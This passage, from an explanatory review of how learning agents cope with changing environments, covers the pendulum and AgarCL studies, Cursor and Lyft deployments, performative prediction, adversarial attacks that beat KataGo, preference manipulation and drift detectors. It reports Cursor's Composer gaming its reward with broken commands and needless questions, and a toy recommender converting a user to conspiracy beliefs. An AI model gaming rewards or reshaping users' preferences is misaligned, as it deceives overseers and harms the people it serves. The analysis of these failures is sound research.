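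One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its strategy and ran the copy with no further learning. With an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that was still learning. With a rusting pendulum, the copies got worse because they had never learned the larger forces that a stiff hinge needs, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The researchers saw the same trend across 30 runs.

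The ordinary pendulum is a good control because only the friction differs. Even so, the design made the outcome very likely, since the friction keeps rising and the frozen copies act only on their current observation. The experiment shows how a strategy can decay, but not how often this happens in practice. It also omits two obvious comparisons: a strategy trained in advance on many levels of friction, and one that engineers retrain at intervals.

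*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer environment called AgarCL, based on the online game Agar.io. The player steers a cell, grows by absorbing food pellets and smaller cells, and avoids larger cells. The rules stay the same, but the effects of an action depend on the cell's size. A cell of mass 1,000 moves about a fifth as fast as a new cell of mass 25, and the view zooms out as the cell grows. When a larger cell eats the player, the player restarts small and the opponent keeps the mass it gained.

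Three standard algorithms failed to learn an effective strategy in the full game, even after 160 million frames, so Mohamed and colleagues made the game easier. They supplied about twice as many pellets and replaced them five times as often, but kept all eight computer-controlled opponents. One of the algorithms, PPO, then learned a reasonable strategy. They froze it at 32 million and 48 million steps and ran the frozen versions with ten random seeds. Both versions were competitive at first but eventually collapsed.

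Since the rules never change, the cause is probably that the frozen agent ends up in situations its training rarely covered, such as an arena where the opponents have had a long time to grow. That would be closer to virtual drift than real drift.

With four opponents instead of eight, PPO found a fairly stable way to collect pellets and avoid the others, and freezing that strategy did not cause the same collapse. But in an appendix to the 2025 preprint, which reports a test with four opponents and 500 pellets, the strategy frozen at 32 million steps did collapse. The one frozen at 48 million steps lasted until the end of the test, but Mohamed and colleagues suspected that it would have collapsed in a longer one, so the easier settings may only delay the problem.

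Continued learning did not fully prevent decline either. In the setting with eight opponents, PPO kept learning, but its performance began to fall before 100 million frames, possibly because of a loss of plasticity. AgarCL is therefore good evidence that a frozen strategy can fail when the rules stay fixed, but weaker evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm will keep working.

### Two products that learn from their users

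Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor, predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject.

In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

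0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, because users' reactions to an older version no longer show accurately how to improve the new one. The company therefore releases an updated version, collects reactions and trains again in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The algorithm would need this short cycle even if programmers' habits never changed.

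The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

This comparison can't establish that agents benefit from never ceasing to learn, although Behdin and colleagues present it as an example of that benefit. The company trained the new model differently from the old one, so a better reward could explain the whole gain. To isolate the effect of continued learning, the company could serve one frozen version to a random group of users while another group received every update. If continued learning matters, the gap between the groups should widen over the following weeks.

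The ride-hailing company Lyft ran a more careful experiment. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe an algorithm that estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. After each trip, it updates the estimate for the place where the trip began:

new value = old value + step × (fare + value at destination − old value)

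Suppose the estimated value of being in Oakland is $225, and a driver there takes a $45 trip to a place valued at $200. The fare and the new location total $245, which is $20 above the estimate. With a step size of one tenth, the estimate for Oakland rises by $2, to $227. The full version also discounts later earnings. Every few seconds, the system uses these values to match waiting riders with available drivers in the way that should earn drivers the most in the long run.

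Lyft compared the old and new algorithms by switching the whole market back and forth between them, because two separate groups of users would still have shared the same drivers. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last more than four hours. With the new algorithm, riders' requests went unmatched 13% less often and riders cancelled 3% less often. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

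This design gives a credible estimate of the new algorithm's overall effect, but it doesn't show how much each of the algorithm's new features contributed. The old algorithm was "myopic", meaning it ignored where a trip would leave the driver, while the new one both looked ahead and updated itself in real time. A fairer test of continued learning would have compared the new algorithm with one that looked ahead but used frozen values. According to Azagirre and colleagues, earlier systems of that kind went perhaps a week between updates.

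Lyft's data show that live updates can respond to a short-lived change. In Miami, the estimated value of a driver rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when riders were plentiful and drivers scarce, and came back down within days. Weekly updates could have missed most of this change.

| Study | Continued learning compared with | Does it isolate continued learning? |
|---|---|---|
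| Rusting Pendulum | Frozen copies of the same agent | Yes, in one simple task |
| AgarCL | Frozen copies of the same agent | Yes, but the learning agent declined too |
| Cursor Tab | The previous model | No, the training method changed as well |
| Lyft | A matcher that ignored future earnings | No, looking ahead was also new |

### Should deployed agents keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues restrict their argument to what they call measurable deployment, where the agent is too limited to find an optimal strategy but still receives a trustworthy reward after release. They argue that no fixed strategy within the agent's reach is optimal in this setting, so the best agents keep using the reward to improve.

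This argument is about the best possible learner, so it doesn't by itself support the advice to let deployed agents learn. An actual learning algorithm may do worse than the frozen strategy it replaces. For example, the constant-step courier permanently abandoned its best route after one burst water main, while a courier with a frozen strategy would have kept using it.

Periodic retraining may also be good enough. Behdin and colleagues count it as continual learning if the agent triggers it, but they object to people choosing the timing, because those people's knowledge then limits when and how the agent improves. The harm from waiting depends on the kind of change. If a strategy loses one percentage point of performance for every week since its last training, the average loss is 2 points with retraining every four weeks and half a point with weekly retraining. Continuous learning can then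 improve on weekly retraining by at most half a point, and any errors the continuous learner makes reduce that gain. For a change that comes and goes within days, as in Miami, weekly retraining may be useless.

In bandit problems, restarts at well-chosen intervals reach the same order of worst-case regret as smoother forgetting, so these results don't favour either side. Cursor Tab falls in between, because each version of the model stays frozen for about two hours until the next one replaces it. Behdin and colleagues themselves tell engineers to ask whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient before investing in anything more.

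Another objection is that broad enough training can prepare a strategy for conditions it hasn't met. Robotics engineers do this by varying friction, mass and lighting in simulation. Behdin and colleagues consider this a useful head start, but argue that a finite training phase can't cover everything a strategy will meet in a long deployment. That is surely true, but a strategy can still be useful if it covers the changes that matter most. Neither the pendulum nor the AgarCL experiment compared continued learning with a strategy trained broadly for the changes to come.

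Feedback can also be missing or wrong. In a factory, instruments may measure how well a robot vacuum cleans every corner, but the same machine gets little feedback in a home. A failing sensor may also mislead it. Behdin and colleagues accept this limit, so they require a reward that can be trusted.

In practice, it can be hard to know whether a reward meets that standard. Cursor later used live training for Composer, its coding agent, with a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often, but the model also learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor had plenty of feedback, but the model found ways to score well without doing the work. A frozen strategy can also exploit its reward, but it can't learn new ways to do so after release.

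Another reason for safety engineers to prefer frozen strategies is that they can test them thoroughly before release. A test of a learning agent covers only its strategy at the time, and continued learning may even change the agent's goals. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen strategy also becomes unsafe as conditions change, and that human intervention carries risks too. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback strategy in case the learning agent misbehaves. Their reply shows that safety test results go out of date, but not that a learning agent is safer overall.

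Lyft reduced the risk by keeping the learning component simple. Its driver values are weighted sums of factors such as area, time and vehicle type. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep neural networks but judged them too opaque for real-time use in such a critical system.

### Fixed rules that adapt

Whether a strategy counts as frozen or learning depends on how we define it. The constant-step courier switched routes after the roadworks, though nobody changed its update rule. Its strategy keeps changing if we define it as a rule that maps the latest trip to a route, but it never changes if we define it as a rule that maps the whole history to a route. Abel and colleagues define agents by their whole histories for this reason and draw no real distinction between an agent and a strategy.

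A frozen strategy with a memory could therefore have handled some of the changes in these experiments. In the Rusting Pendulum, gravity, the agent's own push and friction change the rod's speed at each step. The agent's past observations and actions determine the effects of gravity and the push, so any remaining change must come from friction. If gravity and the push should have added 1 unit of speed to a rod moving at 5 units, but it gained only half a unit, friction removed the other half, which is a tenth of the rod's speed. A fixed rule that remembered the previous step could make this calculation and push harder as the hinge rusted.

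Language models work in a similar way. Their weights usually stay fixed after release, but their behaviour depends on the text in their context, which can include a record of what they have tried and how it turned out. Behdin and colleagues accept that this could count as a form of continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a limited amount of text is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which earlier actions led to a reward.

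Memory alone does not ensure that an agent adapts well. Mohamed and colleagues gave PPO a recurrent network, which carries forward a running summary of past observations. In six small games based on AgarCL, this raised the score in two, lowered it in two and made almost no difference in the other two. These agents were still learning, so the results don't show how well a frozen strategy would use memory. In a study by Xu, Yin and colleagues, language-model agents did worse after an unannounced change when they had more past successes to draw on.

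A fixed rule also needs a good response to the changes it detects. A pendulum strategy trained only at low friction might correctly measure the higher friction of a rusty joint and still push with the wrong force.

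## What if the agent itself, or other agents, cause the change?

The hinge in the Rusting Pendulum would have stiffened no matter what the agent did. In other environments, the agent's own actions cause the change, or other agents cause it by learning. Lyft's matching system, for example, determines where drivers end up, which affects the data it learns from next.

### Predictions that change what they predict

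*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) begins with a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the bank thinks the risk is high, it charges more interest, and the larger payments make default more likely. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once people live with the decisions that model θ supports. Performative risk is the average loss of model θ on its own data, D(θ). Two different models can then claim to be the best:

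- A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data it produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model back.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, so that no other model would do better on the data that other model would itself produce.

A version of their coin-flip example, retold here for the bank, shows the difference. For one group of applicants, suppose that

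default rate = 70% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%)

If the bank starts by forecasting that 50% of the group will default, 70% do. It retrains and forecasts 70%, and 74% default. The next forecasts are 74% and 74.8%, and they settle at 75%, where the forecast matches the default rate.

| Forecast | Default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
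| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast overstates the risk by almost seven percentage points. It still has the lower squared error because it pushes more people into default, which makes the group's outcomes more alike and easier to predict. It is optimal only in minimizing the bank's prediction error. The borrowers would be better off with the stable forecast, and better off still with the first one.

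Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data move for each unit of change in the parameters, γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, and β is the maximum rate at which its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is one fifth in the bank example.

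If people react too strongly to a forecast, there may be no stable forecast for retraining to converge to. Suppose a traffic app forecasts the chance of a jam on a bridge. When the forecast is below one half, everybody takes the bridge and it jams. When it is one half or more, drivers stay away and the bridge is clear. Retraining therefore makes the forecast flip between 0 and 1 forever. Even when people react weakly, retraining can oscillate if the loss doesn't curve enough.

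When the loss function is strongly curved and people react weakly to the model, the stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that in general they can be far apart, and gives conditions under which a learner can minimise performative risk directly instead of retraining until the model stops changing. Retraining is still a common starting point, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several refinements of it, including one that slows the pace to avoid large jumps between versions.

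When retraining no longer changes a model, the model fits its environment partly because the environment has adapted to it. A different model might have produced a better result.

The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. This is reasonable when the people responding to the model have fixed habits, but it fails when the people or programs responding to it are learning too.

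### When the other players are learning

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The opponent at first plays rock 60% of the time and each of the other moves 20%. Later the opponent plays paper 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. The player's average score per round is then:

| Player's move | Opponent plays mostly rock | Opponent plays mostly paper |
|---|---|---|
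| Rock | 0 | −0.4 |
| Paper | 0.4 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.4 | 0.4 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has learned to play paper every time earns 40 points per 100 rounds until the opponent shifts from rock towards paper, and then earns nothing, even though the rules and the player's strategy haven't changed. The opponent had good reason to shift, because against constant paper, rock always loses, paper draws and scissors wins. If the player now switches to scissors, rock becomes attractive to the opponent again, and the two learners can keep adapting to each other in this cycle indefinitely.

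Playing each move a third of the time earns an average of 0 against any opponent, so nobody can exploit it. But the player gives up the 0.4 per round they could have earned from an opponent who favours rock.

Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, treats the general case. Take one agent in a game whose rules never change, and average over what the others currently do:

P_e(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of [ P(s′ | s, a, b) × π_e(b | s) ]

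where b is the others' joint action and π_e is their strategy in episode e. Averaging the rewards in the same way gives tables like the one above. If the others keep their strategies fixed within each episode, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process that matches the agent's experience exactly. When they update between episodes, the agent faces a new decision process each time. The variation budget from the regret bounds therefore depends on how fast the other agents learn.

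Malenfant's main question is how long something the agent has learned will stay useful. He looks at patterns that appear in most successful episodes, such as finding a key before reaching a door, and derives a minimum lifetime:

guaranteed episodes = (margin × success rate) / (partner's largest change per episode × steps per episode)

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its episodes and picks up the key first in 95% of those successes. If an episode has ten steps and the partner shifts at most 0.1% of its probability between actions per episode, the key-first share of successes is sure to stay above 75%, a margin of 0.2, for 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 10) = 10 episodes. If the partner learns half as fast, the guarantee lasts 20 episodes. These are worst-case figures, and the pattern may last forever if the partner stops changing. The pattern's actual lifetime is sure to be inversely proportional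 to the partner's learning rate only if the partner keeps moving in a direction that erodes the pattern.

In a small corridor game that Malenfant could solve exactly, lifetimes followed this rule almost perfectly, as expected, since the game satisfies the rule's assumptions. There is much less evidence from partners that learn. In eight pairings of agents that had to coordinate to collect food, a fall in the pattern's frequency predicted later failures better than a fall in reward, with an average precision of 0.971 against 0.743. But the measure Malenfant had registered in advance scored only 0.526, and he switched to the better one afterwards. The fall in frequency is a promising warning signal, but it still needs to be tested on new pairings.

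### Predicting the shift

The forgetting methods with regret bounds respond after the agent has lost reward. Mey and Oliehoek (2021), in *Environment Shift Games*, propose predicting the change instead, and counting the agent's own actions among its causes. In their example, a fashion company's model correctly predicts that a certain group of customers will like an item. The company floods the market with it, and sales are good at first, but demand then falls because the item is everywhere.

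In their framework, the company adds a "shift variable", in this case consumer demand, to its model. It works out which of its decisions, such as product choices and advertising, influence demand, and which parts of its business depend on demand. It then uses these relationships to plan. If the plan accounts for market saturation reducing demand, the company can hold some stock back.

Adding information to the state sometimes removes the non-stationarity. For example, if traffic follows one set of probabilities at peak hours and another at other times, adding the time of day to the state combines the two into one fixed process.

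Where the company doesn't know how demand will evolve, Mey and Oliehoek treat the unknown part as an opponent that tries to minimise the company's reward, but they limit what it can do. For example, it might be able to reduce demand for some products but not all. Such limits can greatly increase the reward a player can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy against an unlimited opponent is to choose each move with equal probability, which earns nothing on average. A player who knows that the opponent will choose rock at least 60% of the time can guarantee an average of at least 0.2 per round by playing paper.

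Mey and Oliehoek offered the proposal without experiments, and they acknowledge its obstacles. Somebody has to learn the model of the shift, games of this kind are very hard to solve, and no model helps with changes that follow no pattern. They also worry that an agent that understands its effect on the environment will steer the environment to raise its reward, and that its designers may find the long-term effects hard to control.

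### Superhuman Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

Go is a good test of how badly a strategy can fail when the opponent changes, because the rules are fixed and the best programs are far stronger than any human. These programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. Idealised self-play produces a strategy that no opponent can exploit, like choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability.

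Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far real programs are from that ideal in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo was kept frozen, so the attacker faced a stationary problem. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to anticipate its replies. When KataGo played without look-ahead search, the first attacker won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind.

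The researchers blocked that trick and trained again. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

These attackers are bad at Go and lose to human amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents was unaffected, and its results against them did not reveal the weakness.

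KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the resulting networks and tested two more defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

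| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
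| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on the website of FAR.AI, a research institute.)

Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. With a little search, the nine-round program beat each earlier attacker in most games, but a new attacker could still beat it. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the original ring, with differences that a human player would hardly notice. One attacker found a new way to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move.

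The defences still helped, since attackers needed more computing and several did poorly against deeper search. The rise from 27% to 56% at the same depth of search, after further defensive training, probably reflects a better attacker more than a weaker KataGo. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, while finding new attacks to train on took much more. In the nine-round defence, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. Among other remedies, they suggest updating the program while its attackers are still learning, so that the attackers can no longer train against a fixed version.

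More recent evidence comes from human players and is less systematic. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game with cautious, solid play, so the match is weak evidence about exploits. A month later Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing deliberately chaotic moves, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark fits the earlier findings but doesn't test them. It is still unclear whether the strongest networks of late 2026 have the ring weakness.

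### Agents that change the people they serve

The rules of Go define what counts as winning, but an assistant or a recommendation system takes its goal from people, and its actions can change what those people want.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. (It has nothing to do with the model parameters θ above.) Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function gives the odds of both the next situation and the next state of mind:

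T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A person can score the same event differently before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no strategy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. The total is back to zero after two steps and positive from the third step on. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, much as recommendation systems add up clicks, will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

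Holding the system to Bob's original wishes works only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one, and if he changes his mind, it will try to change his mind back. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, since a believer will ask for more of the same. In performative prediction terms, the system and Bob have reached a stable point, but that doesn't show the outcome is good.

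Acting on a person's original wishes can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that acted only on this original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would later rate each step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each.

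| Which preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those at the start | Can lock people in or make them unhappy later |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Current ones, with a ban on influence | Often allows nothing except inaction |
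| Current ones, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All reachable ones, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Reasonable arguments support both earlier and later preferences. People often understand their interests better with experience, which favours the later ones, and a therapy chatbot that held users to their first opinions would be of little use. But a later preference may exist only because the system produced it, in which case the system is being judged by a standard it created. The earlier preference is free of that influence, though it may rest on ignorance.

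Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with exactly the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence look desirable. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with, say, a difficult kind of music that Bob dislikes until he learns to hear it, many people would side with the later Bob. The cases differ in how the change came about and whether it was legitimate. The reward functions don't contain that information, so the mathematics can't determine whether the influence is desirable.

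These toy examples use numbers chosen to make the point, so they show that an incentive exists but not how often real systems act on it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. The comparison is weaker for a system trained on a measured score, because training tends to steer it toward whatever influence raises the score, and a friend is rarely under that kind of pressure.

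## How can an agent tell that its environment has changed?

An agent can monitor its results and respond only when its environment seems to have changed. Restarting on a fixed schedule avoids the need to detect changes, but it discards useful knowledge whenever conditions have stayed the same. Detecting change is difficult because results also vary by chance. A courier who hits two traffic jams in a row may have met lasting roadworks or just had bad luck, and only more trips can show which. A detector that acts on little evidence raises many false alarms, but waiting for a lot of evidence leaves the agent using an outdated strategy for longer.

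### Adding up small surprises

The Page-Hinkley test, named after the statisticians E. S. Page and David Hinkley, is a simple and common detector. Suppose an agent attempts one task per step and normally fails 10% of them. After each task, the test updates a score:

new score = max(0, old score + x − reference mean − allowance)

Here x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the reference mean is the normal failure rate, and the allowance is a margin for changes too small to matter. The test raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

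With a reference mean of 0.10 and an allowance of 0.05, each failure adds 0.85 to the score and each success subtracts 0.15. While the failure rate is 10%, the score changes by an average of 0.10 × 0.85 − 0.90 × 0.15 = −0.05 per step, so it keeps falling back to zero. If the failure rate rises to 30%, the average change becomes 0.30 × 0.85 − 0.70 × 0.15 = +0.15. A score that starts at zero then takes about 3 / 0.15 = 20 steps to reach a threshold of 3. Over those 20 steps, the agent fails about six tasks, compared with about two at the old failure rate.

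Halving the threshold to 1.5 cuts the delay to about 10 steps and prevents about two failures. But two failures in a row now take the score to 1.7 and set off the alarm, even if nothing has changed. The table gives approximate figures, assuming that failures are independent.

| Threshold | Delay after the change | Average gap between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 steps | 54 steps |
| 3 | 20 steps | 360 steps |
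| 6 | 40 steps | 6,000 steps |

The detection delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially. The best threshold therefore depends on how much the agent loses by responding to an alarm. If every false alarm makes the agent relearn something and fail ten tasks in the process, a threshold of 1.5 adds about 0.19 failures per step. That is nearly as bad as never noticing that the failure rate has risen from 10% to 30%. If an alarm only prompts a quick check, the low threshold may be worth using.

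The allowance determines how small a change the test can detect. If the failure rate rises to 17%, the score gains 0.02 per step on average and takes around 150 steps to reach 3. If it rises to 14%, the score still tends to fall, so the alarm will go off only by chance.

### Windows and probabilities

The Page-Hinkley test requires the user to set a normal failure rate, an allowance and a threshold. With ADWIN (adaptive windowing), the user only chooses how readily it may raise false alarms. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and checks many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If their averages differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, ADWIN drops the older part. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so it also makes the agent forget old results at a suitable speed.

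This flexibility makes detection slower. Suppose the window holds 1,000 results with a 10% failure rate, and then the rate rises to 30%. After 20 new results, the gap between the old and new failure rates is only about twice the typical noise. A test that checks hundreds of splits at every step would often find gaps that large by chance. After 100 new results, the gap is more than four times the noise. The Page-Hinkley test needed about 20 steps because it was given the normal failure rate in advance and an allowance suited to the change, and because its threshold permitted fairly frequent false alarms.

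Bayesian change-point detection calculates the probability that the latest change happened at each past step. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time before a change and 30% of the time after it. Each failure triples the odds that a change has happened, since 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, and each success multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. Six failures and 14 successes therefore multiply the odds by about 22. If changes happen once in 1,000 steps on average, the odds of a change at one particular step rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 46. Another 20 steps with the same results would raise them to roughly 1 to 2. The total probability of a recent change is higher still, because the change could also have happened at a neighbouring step.

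Estimating the probability that the environment has changed lets the agent adjust its response. It might explore a little at 30% and relearn at 95%. But the method requires assumptions about how often changes happen and what results look like afterwards. The full version also takes more computation as the history grows, because the change could have happened at any past step.

All these detectors can monitor the agent's results. Cossu and colleagues explain that error-based detectors suit real drift, where the right answers change, while detectors that compare past and present inputs suit virtual drift. Monitoring inputs can give a warning before the agent fails, but it can also raise alarms about changes that don't affect which action is best.

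### A detector that drives adaptation

*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) describes MORPHIN, which adds a Page-Hinkley test to Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state. MORPHIN applies the test to the total reward from each episode. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 300, both among the paper's settings, the test would trigger an alarm in the fourth episode after the reward per episode fell by 100 and stayed there.

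After an alarm, MORPHIN resets its exploration rate to the maximum, so the agent acts at random and then gradually returns to its best-known actions. It keeps the table of values. The learning rate doesn't depend on the alarm at all. It rises whenever the agent is surprised, meaning that an action turns out much better or worse than the table predicted:

step size = base + (maximum − base) / (1 + e^(5 − surprise))

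With a base of 0.1 and, for illustration, a maximum of 0.9, the step size is about 0.11 when there is no surprise, 0.5 when the surprise is 5, and 0.89 when it is 10. With this rule, the courier whose usual 20-minute route suddenly took 40 minutes would raise the estimate to 38 minutes after one trip and switch immediately. But a single 130-minute trip caused by a burst water main would raise the estimate to 119 minutes, so the rule also makes the agent more sensitive to rare, one-off events.

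De la Rosa and colleagues tested MORPHIN on a 9 × 9 grid where the goal moved between opposite corners every 300 episodes. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, whose exploration rate declined once and never rose.

| Average over 1,000 runs | Ordinary Q-learning | MORPHIN |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to settle after the first change | 256 | 136 |
| After the second change | Did not settle within 300 | 175 |
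| After the third change | Did not settle within 300 | 168 |
| Total steps over 1,500 episodes | 40,684 | 23,292 |

MORPHIN needed far fewer steps, but the comparison was easy because the ordinary agent had almost stopped exploring by the time the goal moved. The result therefore shows the value of exploring again after a change, but not how much the detector contributed. To measure that, de la Rosa and colleagues would have needed to compare MORPHIN with an agent that explored at a steady rate or reset its exploration on a schedule. MORPHIN also kept high values for earlier goals, which helped because the goal kept returning to the same two corners. If the goal had never returned, those values would have been out of date.

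At episode 300 of another test, the agent gained the ability to jump. MORPHIN added the new action to its table, explored again and found a shorter path, while the ordinary agent stayed on the old one. This resembles the courier's new bridge, except that MORPHIN was given the new action in its list of options.

The last test was a simulated two-lane junction where the agent controlled the traffic lights. When traffic became heavier at episode 3,000, MORPHIN detected the change and recovered quickly. It did not detect the change to lighter traffic at episode 8,000, because the new rewards were within the range it had already received. Performance improved anyway because the task was easier, but the agent may have missed a better strategy.

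### Monitoring and control

MORPHIN has one process that does the task and another that watches it and sometimes intervenes. The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described human memory in similar terms in 1990. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) explains their distinction between an object level, such as searching memory for a name, and a meta-level that supervises the search. The meta-level receives information through monitoring, such as a feeling that the name is close, and sends down decisions through control, such as whether to keep searching. Only the meta-level has a model of the other level.

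*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) stresses that monitoring and control can exist separately. A courier who complains about the roadworks every day but still takes the same route is monitoring without control. A better detector won't help, because the courier already knows about the problem. An agent that restarts every 10,000 steps regardless of its results has control but no monitoring.

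Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, proposed a "metacognitive loop" to make systems less likely to fail when something unexpected happens. The agent notes an anomaly, assesses it and puts a response in place. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning and reported that it could help systems cope with unexpected changes.

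MORPHIN responds to every alarm in the same way, without first assessing the anomaly. Assessment would let an agent respond to a broken sensor differently from a moved goal. *Toward Domain Neutral Human Level Metacognition* describes an attempt to generalize this step using three structured catalogues that help an agent classify an anomaly and choose a response. The paper applies them to a simulated autonomous vehicle. The catalogues' usefulness depends on their categories, and the most important anomalies may not fit any of them.

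### Do language-model agents notice?

Language-model agents can in principle assess an anomaly without a catalogue by reasoning about what went wrong, but they first have to notice it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and introduced one fault into their tools. In some trials the tool returned an explicit error, for instance because it had timed out or a parameter had been renamed. In others it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

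Agents treated a tool call's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where it was an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where it was a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable trials where the tool call had worked, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they spotted wrong values. Asking two of the models to check every result made no clear difference. Versions of the models trained to reason at length noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than the ordinary versions. The reasoning versions were more likely to change their next action but no better at completing the task.

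These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and Kraishan counted an agent as noticing only if it said so. Each fault occurred just once, so the tests are better evidence about sudden faults than about lasting changes. The gap between explicit errors and wrong values still matters, because a changed environment often produces no error message.

*AdaExploreBench* tests how more recent models handle lasting changes. Agents must discover a hidden rule that determines which of four actions is best in each case, and they can invent test cases to investigate it. Partway through, without warning, the test replaces one factor in the rule and reverses the effect of another. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, six of the eight models did better than chance before the change. They lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after it, and by the end they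 were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Scores for identifying what had changed ranged from 6 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B to 64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

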